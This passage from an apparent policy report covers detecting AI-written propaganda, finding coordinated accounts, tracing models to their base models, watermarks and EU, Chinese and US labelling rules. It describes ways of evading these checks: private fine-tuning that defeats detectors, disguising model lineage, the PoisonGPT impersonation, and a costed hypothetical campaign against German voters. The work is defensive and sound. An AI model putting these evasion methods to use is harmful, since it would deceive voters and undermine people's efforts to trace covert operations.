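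These results probably overstate how well the classifiers work. The Twitter accounts came from an earlier dataset by other researchers, who found them through posts that revealed what the accounts were. The dataset also predates models that write as well as current ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes a more general problem with such tests, which often compare bots with randomly chosen users. It recommends comparing them with genuine users who post just as often.

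More importantly, the training examples came from prompted models. Trokhymovych and colleagues thought tuned models were less likely to be deployed at scale because tuning takes far more resources than prompting. That may be true of tuning a separate model to imitate each person, but Dawkins and colleagues taught their models a general social media style very cheaply.

Averaging scores across an account's posts could help a classifier that was trained on text from a close relative of the private model and is right about 70% of the time on single posts. It can't help a detector that scores tuned posts the same as human ones, as GPTZero apparently did. Testing the classifier on whole accounts would show whether private tuning defeats text detection or only means that detection needs more text.

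### Detection in local languages

Most research on text detectors has used English, and a detector can fail badly in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on 3,811 human-written Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT and thousands of passages by nine AI systems. One English-trained detector flagged 81% of the human passages as AI-written, and another flagged 80% of student essays and reports published online. When Ozaman reset the cut-offs of five English-trained detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

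Classifiers trained on Kazakh did much better, but they often missed text from models adapted to the language. After its cut-off was reset on a separate sample of human-written Kazakh, one classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of human passages. It caught at least 97% of the text from each global model, including two that were not in its training data. But it caught only 47% of passages by KazLLM and 63% of those by Sherkala, two derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Kazakh.

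These models are public and were not made for propaganda, but they suggest that a locally adapted model can escape a detector even if nobody tuned it to imitate social media. However, Ozaman had only 160 test passages from the two models, and the models' small size or Llama base may explain the result just as well as their Kazakh training.

Adding the two models' output to the training data raised the detection rates to 77% and 80%. But at its default cut-off, the new classifier also flagged 82% of 50-word excerpts of human writing. The Kazakh models tended to write briefly, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat short texts as machine-written. That would make it unusable on social media, where nearly every post is short.

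Combining another version of the classifier with Binoculars worked somewhat better, because the two methods missed different passages. The combined detector caught 61% of the Kazakh models' text and wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages. Ozaman calculates that about 83% of its flags would be correct if one submission in 20 were machine-written. By the formula above, that share would fall to about 8% if one submission in 1,000 were machine-written.

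Ozaman checked a sample of 52 human passages and found only 33 fully valid. Some of the others were broken or read like machine translation. The exact false-alarm rates are therefore uncertain, but the failure of the English-trained detectors is too large to be explained by flawed passages.

Other researchers are trying to make detectors less dependent on particular models. *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) proposes rewriting a text without changing its meaning and measuring how its internal representation changes. Its two methods outperformed earlier ones across 11 languages and also worked on text from models they had not been trained on. Testing them on text from privately tuned models would be more informative for cases like these.

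### Evidence that doesn't depend on wording

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report for NATO's strategic communications centre, recommends prioritising coordination and patterns of behaviour over linguistic clues. This is sound, but a language model can remove some of the behavioural signals too.

| Signal | Does it work if every post is unique? | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
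| Repeated sentences | No | Honest sites also reprint news agency text |
| Shared links | Yes, if the posts contain them | Genuine supporters share the same links |
| Posting times | Yes, if accounts post together | Genuine users react to the same events |
| Similar meaning | Yes, if the campaign posts often | Like-minded channels cover the same stories |
| Shared servers and registration batches | Yes | Unrelated sites may use the same hosting company |
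| Leaked instructions | Yes | Many articles contain none, and honest publishers also use AI |

Operators who use language models don't necessarily make every post unique. CopyCop's French sites, for example, repeated many sentences across articles. Some articles also contained leaked comments about the model's task, which would identify the text as machine-written however well someone had tuned the model.

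Investigators also learned a lot about CopyCop without analysing its text. Recorded Future found that the operators had registered all 35 of the network's new American sites on 29 January 2025. Most used Cloudflare, which hides a site's real server, but Recorded Future concluded that all 35 were almost certainly on the same server. A site from the network's fake fact-checking group also used that server. The operators had registered clusters of French sites with at least 43 throwaway email addresses, which the investigators also found.

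These connections led to a site that no text detector would have found, because it published no AI-generated articles. It claimed to represent a French royalist party and was registered in August 2024, before most of the network's other French sites, but it used the same hosting as the newer ones.

One shared server is weak evidence, because hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same machines. It is much stronger when combined with a common registration date and copied pages. This method works best for websites, whose registration and hosting details are often partly public. Social media platforms can see the equivalent details for accounts, such as devices and network addresses, but outsiders can't.

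### Finding accounts that work together

Coordination is hard to study because researchers rarely know which real accounts are working together. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoided this problem by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real Telegram data, without posting anything online. The data covered 195 channels that discussed the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, which published ordinary posts as cover and pushed fictional claims written by an open-weight model.

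Each traditional method detected only campaigns that coordinated in a particular way. Searching for identical text worked perfectly when channels copied one another, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel posted its own version. Searching for shared links or simultaneous posts also failed on campaigns that didn't use them.

Comparing meaning worked much better. A multilingual model converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers even if one was in Russian and the other in English. The researchers then counted the closely matching pairs of posts between two channels, c, and allowed for how much the channels published:

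strength of link = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Suppose two campaign channels publish 200 posts each and have 40 matching pairs, which gives a link of 0.2. Two large news channels with 2,000 posts each might have 100 matching pairs because they cover the same war, but their link is 0.05. Without this correction, the method ranked big news channels above the campaigns.

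When channels made four campaign posts a day, this method found every campaign, with an AUC of 1.00. It was much less useful for campaigns that made one vaguely worded post a day. The AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

A detector with a high AUC can therefore still have the same base-rate problem as text detectors. Catching 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns meant wrongly flagging 17% of the real ones. The false alarms affected 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels and 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough, but channels that repeat the same sources are clearly more likely to be falsely accused.

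Genuine users can look coordinated too, because viral trends and shared identities can align people's behaviour without any plan (*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, 2026). Deliberate coordination isn't necessarily political. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studies 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X and their 495 million posts, and its title suggests that much of this activity had a commercial purpose. None of these patterns shows that a machine wrote the posts, since paid writers could produce them too.

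Coordination may become harder to detect as more ordinary users write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which the same open-weight model wrote posts for the ordinary channels. Even comparing the meaning of posts then did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6, mainly because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. Real users rely on many different models and still write much of their own text, so the simulation exaggerates the problem.

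When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. Better detectors alone won't solve this problem. To tell a campaign from the people it has persuaded, an investigator needs to know who made the claim first and how the accounts behaved before they adopted it.

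## Tracing a text or a model back to its base model

Investigators who have established that a machine wrote a set of posts may want to know which model it was. They can usually identify its base model in minutes if they have the model's weights. With only the text, they can often name only a likely family of models, and that family may be from the wrong company.

| What the investigator has | Typical case | What it can usually show |
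|---|---|---|
| Text only | Articles on a fake news site | A likely model family |
| Answers to their own questions | A public chatbot | A possible base model, with many misses |
| Weights | A model published for download or found on a seized server | The base model, with few errors |

Covert campaigns normally leave only text, so the most reliable methods are the ones investigators can use least often.

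### The rewriting test

When people ask a language model to improve a text, it tends to change machine-written text less than human text. A detection method called RAIDAR turns this habit into a test:

1. Ask a candidate model to rewrite a suspect article, with a prompt such as "Polish this text in French".
2. Count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the original into the rewrite. This number is the edit distance.
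3. Convert it into a similarity score, where 1 means that the model changed nothing:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

4. Do the same with human-written articles on similar subjects and compare the averages.

Suppose an article has 1,500 characters, a model's rewrite of it is slightly shorter, and the edit distance between them is 600. The similarity is 1 − 600/1,500 = 0.60. If human-written articles average 0.50 with the same model, the model has changed the suspect article less, as one would expect if that model or a closely related one had written the article.

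Icard and colleagues ran this test on PROPAGIA, their collection of CopyCop's French articles, using mainstream French press for comparison. They had seven models rewrite every article with seven different prompts. Three of the models were suspects because of Recorded Future's report, and the other four served as controls.

| Rewriting model | Suspect? | Did it change CopyCop's articles less than the human ones? |
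|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes |
| Two derivatives of Llama 3 8B | Yes | Yes, both |
| Mistral 7B | No | Yes, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr 7B, a derivative of Mistral 7B | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | No, it changed them more |

All three Llama models fit the prediction, which supports Recorded Future's account. But the strongest result came from Mistral, which nobody had suspected. The operators may have used both families, or Llama 3 and Mistral models may edit text in similar ways. The test can't distinguish between these explanations or tell Llama 3.1 from the two derivatives.

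Another possibility is that the test mostly detects machine writing, which is what RAIDAR was designed to do. Gemma's result suggests that other differences between the collections also affect the outcome. For example, the mainstream articles contain about three times as many quotations, and a model that leaves quotations alone would change those articles less. To check the method, researchers could have each candidate model write French articles from the same sources and see whether the test identifies which model wrote them.

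The gap between the two collections explains only about 2% of the variation between articles, so the test is of very little use for judging a single article. It is also slow, taking an average of 95.5 processor-hours per model. Testing all seven models took about 668 processor-hours, which would cost just under $2,000 at the H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour. A government agency could afford that, but testing every popular derivative this way would be impractical.

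### Naming the family from the text

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach on text whose source they knew. They trained five small adapters for one open-weight model, each to predict the writing of a different model family (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama). Their program attributes a new text to the family whose adapter gives the text's tokens the highest probability. It limits how much each token counts, so a few odd words can't decide the result.

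| Test texts | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Same model versions and kinds of writing as in training | 99.7% |
| New kinds of writing | 98.0% |
| Newer model versions | 84.3% |
| Both new | 74.3% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the best earlier method scored 65% in the hardest test. An accuracy of 74% can give investigators a lead, but it is too low to support an accusation. The texts were also 90 to 220 words long, much longer than most social media posts.

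A more serious problem for tracing derivatives is that the program may identify the model that generated the training examples instead of the base model. Ko and colleagues examined six models that other people had trained on the output of GPT, Claude or Gemini. For each one, the program attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the model that had supplied the training examples. Two of the six were built on Qwen and Llama but trained on GPT's output, and the program attributed both to GPT.

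If an operator has Claude draft a thousand slanted answers and trains Llama on them, the posts Llama then writes may look like Claude's. Anthropic might find the account used to draft the answers, but it would have no record of the posts.

Even an unmodified open-weight model can be mistaken for another company's model. When GPT, Claude and Gemini were the only options, the program attributed 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85% of Kimi K2.6's to Claude. This resemblance doesn't prove that the Chinese developers trained on those models' output, but it means an investigator can't assume that posts resembling Claude's writing came from Anthropic's servers.

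None of these tests covered models tuned on real people's posts. In experiments by Dawkins and colleagues, this kind of tuning defeated commercial detectors, and it might also hide a model's base family.

### Evidence from the order of the training data

A model's developer can get stronger evidence from its records of the order of the training data. Models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model should not favour text that came late in another model's training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong between the training order and the suspect text or model if the two were unrelated.

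The simpler of the two methods for text looks for eight-token phrases that also appear in the training data and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in training. With text from an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter model, it needed about 1.3 million tokens, or 32,000 posts of 40 tokens each, to reach a typical p-value of 0.025. PROPAGIA contains only about 660,000 tokens. With 640,000, the typical p-value was 0.3, too high to count as evidence that the text came from the model.

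The other method needs much less text. The developer repeats the last part of training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the original model gives the suspect text a higher probability than these copies do. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06.

Fine-tuning weakens this evidence. In experiments on very small models trained on children's stories, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as much text as the original training used. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion, or 10,000 times the size of a 4-million-token political tuning run. The method might therefore still work after such a run, but results from these small models may not carry over to Llama.

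Outsiders can't run either test without knowing the order of the training data, which the developers of most popular open-weight models don't publish. Meta could try the second test on CopyCop's articles. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to reveal everything could disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Questioning the model

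If investigators can question a suspect model, they can compare its answers with those of possible base models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the same random prompts and recorded only the next token from each. A model derived from another should match it more often than it matches unrelated control models. Suppose a suspect model gives the same token as Llama on 640 of 1,000 prompts, but matches each control model on at most 450. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the suspect model probably comes from Llama.

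In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the matches this method reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. It can miss heavily modified models and wrongly match unrelated models that learned from similar data. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test it against people trying to hide a model's origin.

Other query methods have done worse. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 149 models to test fingerprints, the features that a derivative inherits from its base model. None of the four query methods tested had an AUC above 0.72. On models tuned with LoRA or similar techniques, AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.66, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

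*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on this benchmark among query methods that don't need training on labelled examples. Its method introduces typing errors into a question and measures how the answer changes, assuming that related models react similarly. It uses 200 answers from each model. Its AUC was 0.78, and it caught 40% of derivatives with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A method trained on labelled examples had a slightly higher AUC, 0.81, but caught only 29%. Both detection rates may be lower for tuned models, because the benchmark also includes copies that differ only in their settings, which earlier methods recognised more easily than tuned models.

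Investigators also need to account for the number of base models they test. If each comparison has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, checking an unrelated model against 13 candidates would produce at least one false match about 12% of the time.

Again, developers can trace derivatives more reliably by using their own training records. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their training-order test to more than 40 derivatives by measuring the probability each one assigned to the original training text. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. The three derivatives with the weakest results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the tuning that obscured their origin had also reduced their quality.

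Investigators can use query tests on a public chatbot whose origin is concealed, but not on a fake news site, which has no chat box. They could try to question a bot that replies to comments, though 200 strange messages would probably alert its operator.

### Comparing weights

Tests on a model's weights are much more reliable than tests that query the model. The table compares the most accurate weight-based method in Shao and colleagues' benchmark with the query-based method that had the highest overall AUC. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and merging combines the weights of two or more models.

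| Change to the base model | AUC from weights | AUC from queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| LoRA and similar methods | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Quantisation | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Merging | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The weight method took 44 seconds to process four models, and the query method took about three hours.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses two models' weights to determine whether they were trained separately. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units, and their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Similar units in two separately trained models would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar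 unit in the other and checks whether their positions match.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. These included Llama 2 and a derivative trained on another 750 billion tokens, far more than any political fine-tuning would need. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Llama 2. It correctly found no relation between two models trained on the same data from different random starting points.

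Someone could try to disguise a copied model by rearranging its internal parts. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand this, and it still detected a derivative after they had replaced and retrained individual parts of its layers. The test can also match parts of models with different designs. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

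Weight tests also avoid confusing a base model with a teacher, the model whose output it was trained on. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) perfectly separated true descendants from models that had only learned from another model's output, though they tested mainly small and older models. If an operator trained Llama on answers written by Claude, a weight test would still identify Llama as the base model, even though the text might resemble Claude's.

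Merged models cause most of the remaining difficulty. The method in *SELF* (2025) was 99.6% accurate on 65 models, but it and the other methods tested all missed a merged model that contained only a little of the base model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fingerprint based on how models refuse requests matched all 76 derivatives to the correct base family out of six, though the margins were narrowest for merged models.

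A match doesn't show that anyone gave the model a slant. It also doesn't show which of two related models came first, since two derivatives of the same base model will match each other. Once investigators know the base model, they can subtract its weights from the derivative's. If the operator used LoRA, the difference is the correction BA, apart from rounding. The difference shows which parts of the model changed, but investigators still have to ask both models political questions to find out what the change did.

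### Watermarks in open weights

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as coming from a particular model. Providers of hosted models can add one as their servers generate the text, but people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can skip that step. Researchers have therefore tried to build watermarks into the weights.

In a common design, the watermark makes the model slightly favour half of the possible tokens, chosen by a secret rule. Unmarked text should contain about 50% favoured tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, the probability of this by chance is less than one in 10,000. For 26 of 40 tokens, the proportion is the same but the probability is about 4%, so a single short post is weak evidence.

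Fine-tuning and merging can weaken these patterns. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that existing watermarks were generally not durable, although quantisation did them little harm. The method in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) improves on them. With it, merging a watermarked model with a fine-tuned one always left a stronger watermark than fine-tuning alone.

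*OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after a model is trained on instructions and answers, its watermark can stay strong in general text but fade when the model follows instructions. This makes the watermark less useful for tracing propaganda, since operators often tune a model on questions and answers and then instruct it to write posts.

Before releasing a model, developers can also teach it secret answers to particular questions. One method described in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses 1,024 question-and-answer pairs, including the answer "Deutsch" to a question about Germany's official language. An investigator who knows the pairs can use them to test a suspect chatbot, but they don't help if the investigator has only a text.

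Developers have to apply both techniques before they release a model. They can't add them to the copies of Llama, Qwen and Mistral that people already have, and an operator can choose a base model without a watermark.

### Lineage records and signatures

Hugging Face lets people who upload a model record which base model they used and whether theirs is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. The site uses these records to display a family tree of models. Uploaders can leave the entry blank or name the wrong base model, but comparing the models' weights can reveal a false entry.

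In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security showed how a false name could mislead users. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model performed almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark, so an ordinary test would not have exposed it. PoisonGPT changed only one fact, but someone could distribute a politically slanted model in the same way.

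Model signing defends against this kind of impersonation. The developer's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the model's files and signs it with a private key. Users recalculate the hash and check the signature with the developer's public key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check fails. Users also have to check whose signature it is, because an impostor can put their own valid signature on an altered model.

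Signatures protect people who want a genuine model. Neither signatures nor lineage records can expose an operator who downloads a genuine, signed copy of Llama, tunes it on a private machine and publishes only the posts it generates.

### From the model to the operator

Even a certain match with a base model is weak evidence of who used it. Popular open-weight models have millions of downloads, and their licences let people in most countries use them. If the rewriting test had matched only Llama 3, the result would have been consistent with John Mark Dougan's own remarks about his model, but it would have fitted many other people equally well. The servers and website registrations are much better evidence of who runs CopyCop.

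A privately fine-tuned model is more distinctive than its base model, because separate training runs almost never produce exactly the same weights. If police found the same unpublished adapter on the servers of two apparently unrelated campaigns, it would be strong evidence that the campaigns had shared files or a supplier. Investigators would need a seizure, a leak or a hosting company's help to get the files for comparison.

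## What developers, platforms and governments can do

Measures aimed at models do little against an operator who fine-tunes one privately and never publishes it. That operator still needs accounts, websites and money to reach readers, so measures aimed at those are more likely to work.

As a test case, suppose a client pays five people outside the EU to influence German voters. They download an 8-billion-parameter model and spend a few dollars on a rented processor to tune it on 4,000 slanted answers. They use it to write short posts for social media accounts and longer articles for a fake local news site, and they keep the tuned model private.

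### Before a model is released

A developer can filter propaganda out of the training data, as Tilde did for its model of European languages. This protects people who use the model as released, but it doesn't stop a team from fine-tuning the model on its own slanted text. Filtering may also leave other users with a model that is less informative about the filtered subjects.

*Friend or Foe* suggests adding text instead, so that a model has seen disputed facts documented by many sources. Its evidence is that all four models gave the same answer in Russian on the annexation of Crimea, a subject with extensive international legal documentation. But all four share a base, Gemma, and two of the answers were identical word for word, so fine-tuning may have left Gemma's answer unchanged. The result doesn't show that a model's answers on well-documented facts would withstand a deliberate attempt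 to change them.

Developers could also test how easily a model's views shift. Graham and colleagues have published their training sets and test questions, so a developer could tune copies of a new model on the training sets, measure the shifts with the questions, and report them with its other safety results. The processor time would cost a few dollars for a small model. The results would help a ministry or company choose a base model whose views stay stable under light, well-meant tuning. They would not stop a team that wants to shift the model's views, because it can add examples or train for longer.

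In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a few testers or publishes a weaker version. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, with almost nine months between the first version and the largest. Staging gives researchers time to find problems while the developer can still change its plans, but researchers and smaller companies have to wait for the full model. Staging offers no further protection once the full model is released.

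Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model to create disinformation, whereas many Qwen models have a standard open-source licence with no such ban. A ban gives the developer grounds to act against a company it can identify, and careful companies will take it into account. CopyCop's probable use of a Llama 3 derivative suggests that such bans don't deter covert operators.

These measures apply only to future models. Nobody can recall the models people have already downloaded, which are good enough for the team's purposes. Tighter release rules might keep later, more capable models away from operators who want to automate a whole campaign, but the rules would do almost nothing to prevent slanted text.

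### Model hubs and tuning services

Model hubs can remove a model, restrict who downloads it or require its uploader to describe it. Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022, but people had already copied it. Removal still makes a model harder to find, which matters most when it is meant for ordinary people who would not know where else to look.

Hubs evidently tolerate a good deal of modification. *Friend or Foe* cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,000 Hugging Face repositories, in which Sokhansanj found a substantial and growing number of models deliberately altered to weaken their safeguards. A ban on politically slanted models would be harder to enforce than a ban on models with weakened safeguards, because a hub would have to decide which opinions count as neutral. It would also apply to research models such as OpinionGPT.

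A hub would do better to disclose a model's political leanings than to remove the model. The hub could ask every new model the same 150 political questions five times and publish the results next to the base model's. At 300 tokens per answer, each model would generate 225,000 tokens, which would take about two minutes of processor time and cost 10 cents at the speeds and prices used earlier for generating posts. Scoring the answers would cost extra, and uploaders could train their models to do well on known questions. The test would still reveal many accidental shifts, but it would miss the team because they upload nothing.

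Companies that tune models for customers can see the training data, so they are better placed to notice a problem. Yet OpenAI's screening let through every dataset that Graham and colleagues used. This kind of screening checks the examples for harmful content, and an answer that defends lower taxes contains none. The slant comes from training the model on 200 such answers and no others.

A service could instead test the tuned model before handing it over, using questions on subjects the training data didn't cover. This would have caught most of the shifts Graham and colleagues found. It would also flag a company that tuned a model on ordinary HR guidance, and a party that openly wanted a chatbot to argue for its programme. Warning these customers would be better than refusing them, and the service could refuse only customers it has other reasons to suspect.

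The team would avoid all of this by renting a processor. The rental company would see half an hour of computing much like any other customer's.

### Accounts, websites and money

Platforms can raise an operator's costs far more than model developers can. In the earlier example, the accounts needed for a million posts cost $10,000. If the platform removes accounts twice as fast, the operator has to spend another $10,000, whereas doubling the price of processors would add about $16.

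A platform that takes down accounts on signs of coordination alone will remove some genuine supporters of a cause. Operators also come back, as Stop News did after OpenAI exposed it. Published reports usually count the accounts a platform removed, which doesn't show how many people the campaign would otherwise have reached.

Authorities can seize a website's domain name. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated Western news sites. A seized site loses the visitors and search rankings it has built up, so seizures hurt established sites most. They achieve much less against a network like CopyCop, which registers sites by the hundred. A government could also use this power against real newspapers, so a court should review each seizure.

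Exposing an influence operation works even without control over the platform or domain it uses. It lets editors, advertisers and other platforms cut ties with a site, and it warns people who might otherwise repeat the site's stories. But a government that publicly denounces an account with 172 followers will give it a far larger audience. Investigators can report such small operations privately to platforms and publish when a story begins to spread.

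Sanctions make it harder for an operation's backers to pay for hosting, travel and staff. The US sanctioned one of CopyCop's backers in December 2024, and the network set up more than 300 sites over the next nine months. The sanctions didn't stop the network, though it might have set up more sites without them.

Labelling AI-written posts is the weakest of the platform measures. A platform can label a post if the author declares that AI wrote it, if the text carries a watermark, or if a detector recognises it. A team running an influence operation wouldn't declare or watermark its posts, and detectors would probably miss them if the team had tuned its model to write like real users. The labels would therefore appear mainly on honest people's posts, and readers might assume that a person wrote any post without one. Labelling an account as run by a foreign government is more useful, because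 that label is based on evidence about who runs the account.

### EU rules on AI-generated text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on providers, who develop an AI system and offer it or use it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

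The team would probably be both a provider and a deployer. Being outside the EU doesn't exempt it, because it intends people in the EU to read the output.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply to the team? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Yes, if its accounts reply to people automatically |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it | Provider | Yes, though very short texts get an exemption from watermarking |
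| Disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Yes, unless a person properly reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

The watermarking exemption is in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code requires an invisible watermark in generated text but exempts anything under 200 tokens. A typical social media post has about 40. Free-form text also can't carry metadata, so even a company that follows the code can produce unmarked political posts. The team's news articles would be long enough to need a watermark.

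The disclosure duty fits fake news sites well. In the European Commission's example, a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate human review would have to label them. A publisher is exempt only if someone with relevant knowledge checks the substance of the text, including its facts, and the publisher makes the responsible person or body easy to identify. Spelling checks and reviews by another AI system don't count. CopyCop would easily fail this test, since it published its own model's error messages.

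The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so an unpaid activist may not have to disclose that the comments they post are machine-written. The exemption doesn't cover the team, because a client pays for its work.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If the team works through a firm with a turnover of €400,000, the most it can be fined is €12,000. An authority would also have to identify the team and collect the money abroad.

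Enforcement of the EU's marking rules has barely begun. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Poland's enforcement office, the first in the EU, opened on 28 October and that common technical standards for marking are still being drafted. Under the code, companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems.

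Article 50 also covers open-source AI systems, but not a bare model that someone publishes for others to build on. The Commission encourages the developers of such models to add marks, but nobody has to put a watermark into the weights the team downloads. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to the code by the end of July, including Meta, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Hugging Face are not on its published list, though they can comply in other ways.

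The rules will have more effect on campaigns that use hosted models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. The code also requires companies to offer tools, usually free, for checking whether their systems produced a text. These tools should make it easier for a journalist who suspects a network like the one LKM ran on Claude to check its articles. They also give operators who worry about being detected another reason to switch to a private model.

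Platforms that only carry other people's text are not deployers, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This is a more promising way to reach the team, because regulators can find and fine the platform, the platform can see the accounts, and the duty applies whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

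### When tuning makes someone a model provider

Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

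If the person can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the 10^25 operations at which that category starts.

The team is far from reaching either threshold. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula.

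| | Operations | Processor cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The team's tuning run | 1.92 × 10^17 | $1.57 |
| Fallback threshold | 3.3 × 10^22 | about $273,000 |
| A third of Llama 3 8B's training | 2.4 × 10^23 | about $2 million |

The team would need about 1.25 million times as much computing power to reach the main threshold. Training on the whole archive of 530,000 scripted Chinese articles would also fall far short. The Commission accepts that few modifications now qualify and says it may change its approach.

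A much lower computing threshold would do little good. It would cover thousands of small companies and universities that adapt models for ordinary reasons, and a team running an influence operation would ignore it. The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of political change, since training on a couple of hundred short answers can shift a model's views without making it more capable.

Even above the threshold, developers who modify a model mainly have to document the change, respect copyright and summarise the added training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of most open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, but must still publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027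 to comply. If the summaries are detailed enough, they could help someone choosing a base model for a small language see whether a model was trained heavily on state media.

### Labelling rules in China and the United States

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put a visible label on generated text, images, audio and video, and to record the origin in the file's metadata. Users who publish generated material online must declare it. Platforms check for metadata and other signs, and label a post as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A service can give a user unlabelled output on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

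These rules go further than the EU's because they require platforms to look for unmarked AI content themselves. This also means more posts will be wrongly labelled, especially in minority languages if detectors work as poorly in those languages as they do in Kazakh. The same regulatory system requires public chatbots to uphold official values, so it helps the state control what people read as well as informing them about AI content.

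The rules would apply to the team if it posted on a Chinese platform, but not to its posts to Germans on other platforms. They would also largely not cover a team inside China that ran a private model to write for foreigners, because they target services and platforms for the public in China.

The United States relies on narrower laws, partly because the First Amendment limits what the government can require of political speech. Several could matter here:

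- California's bot law of 2018 forbids using an automated account to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes;
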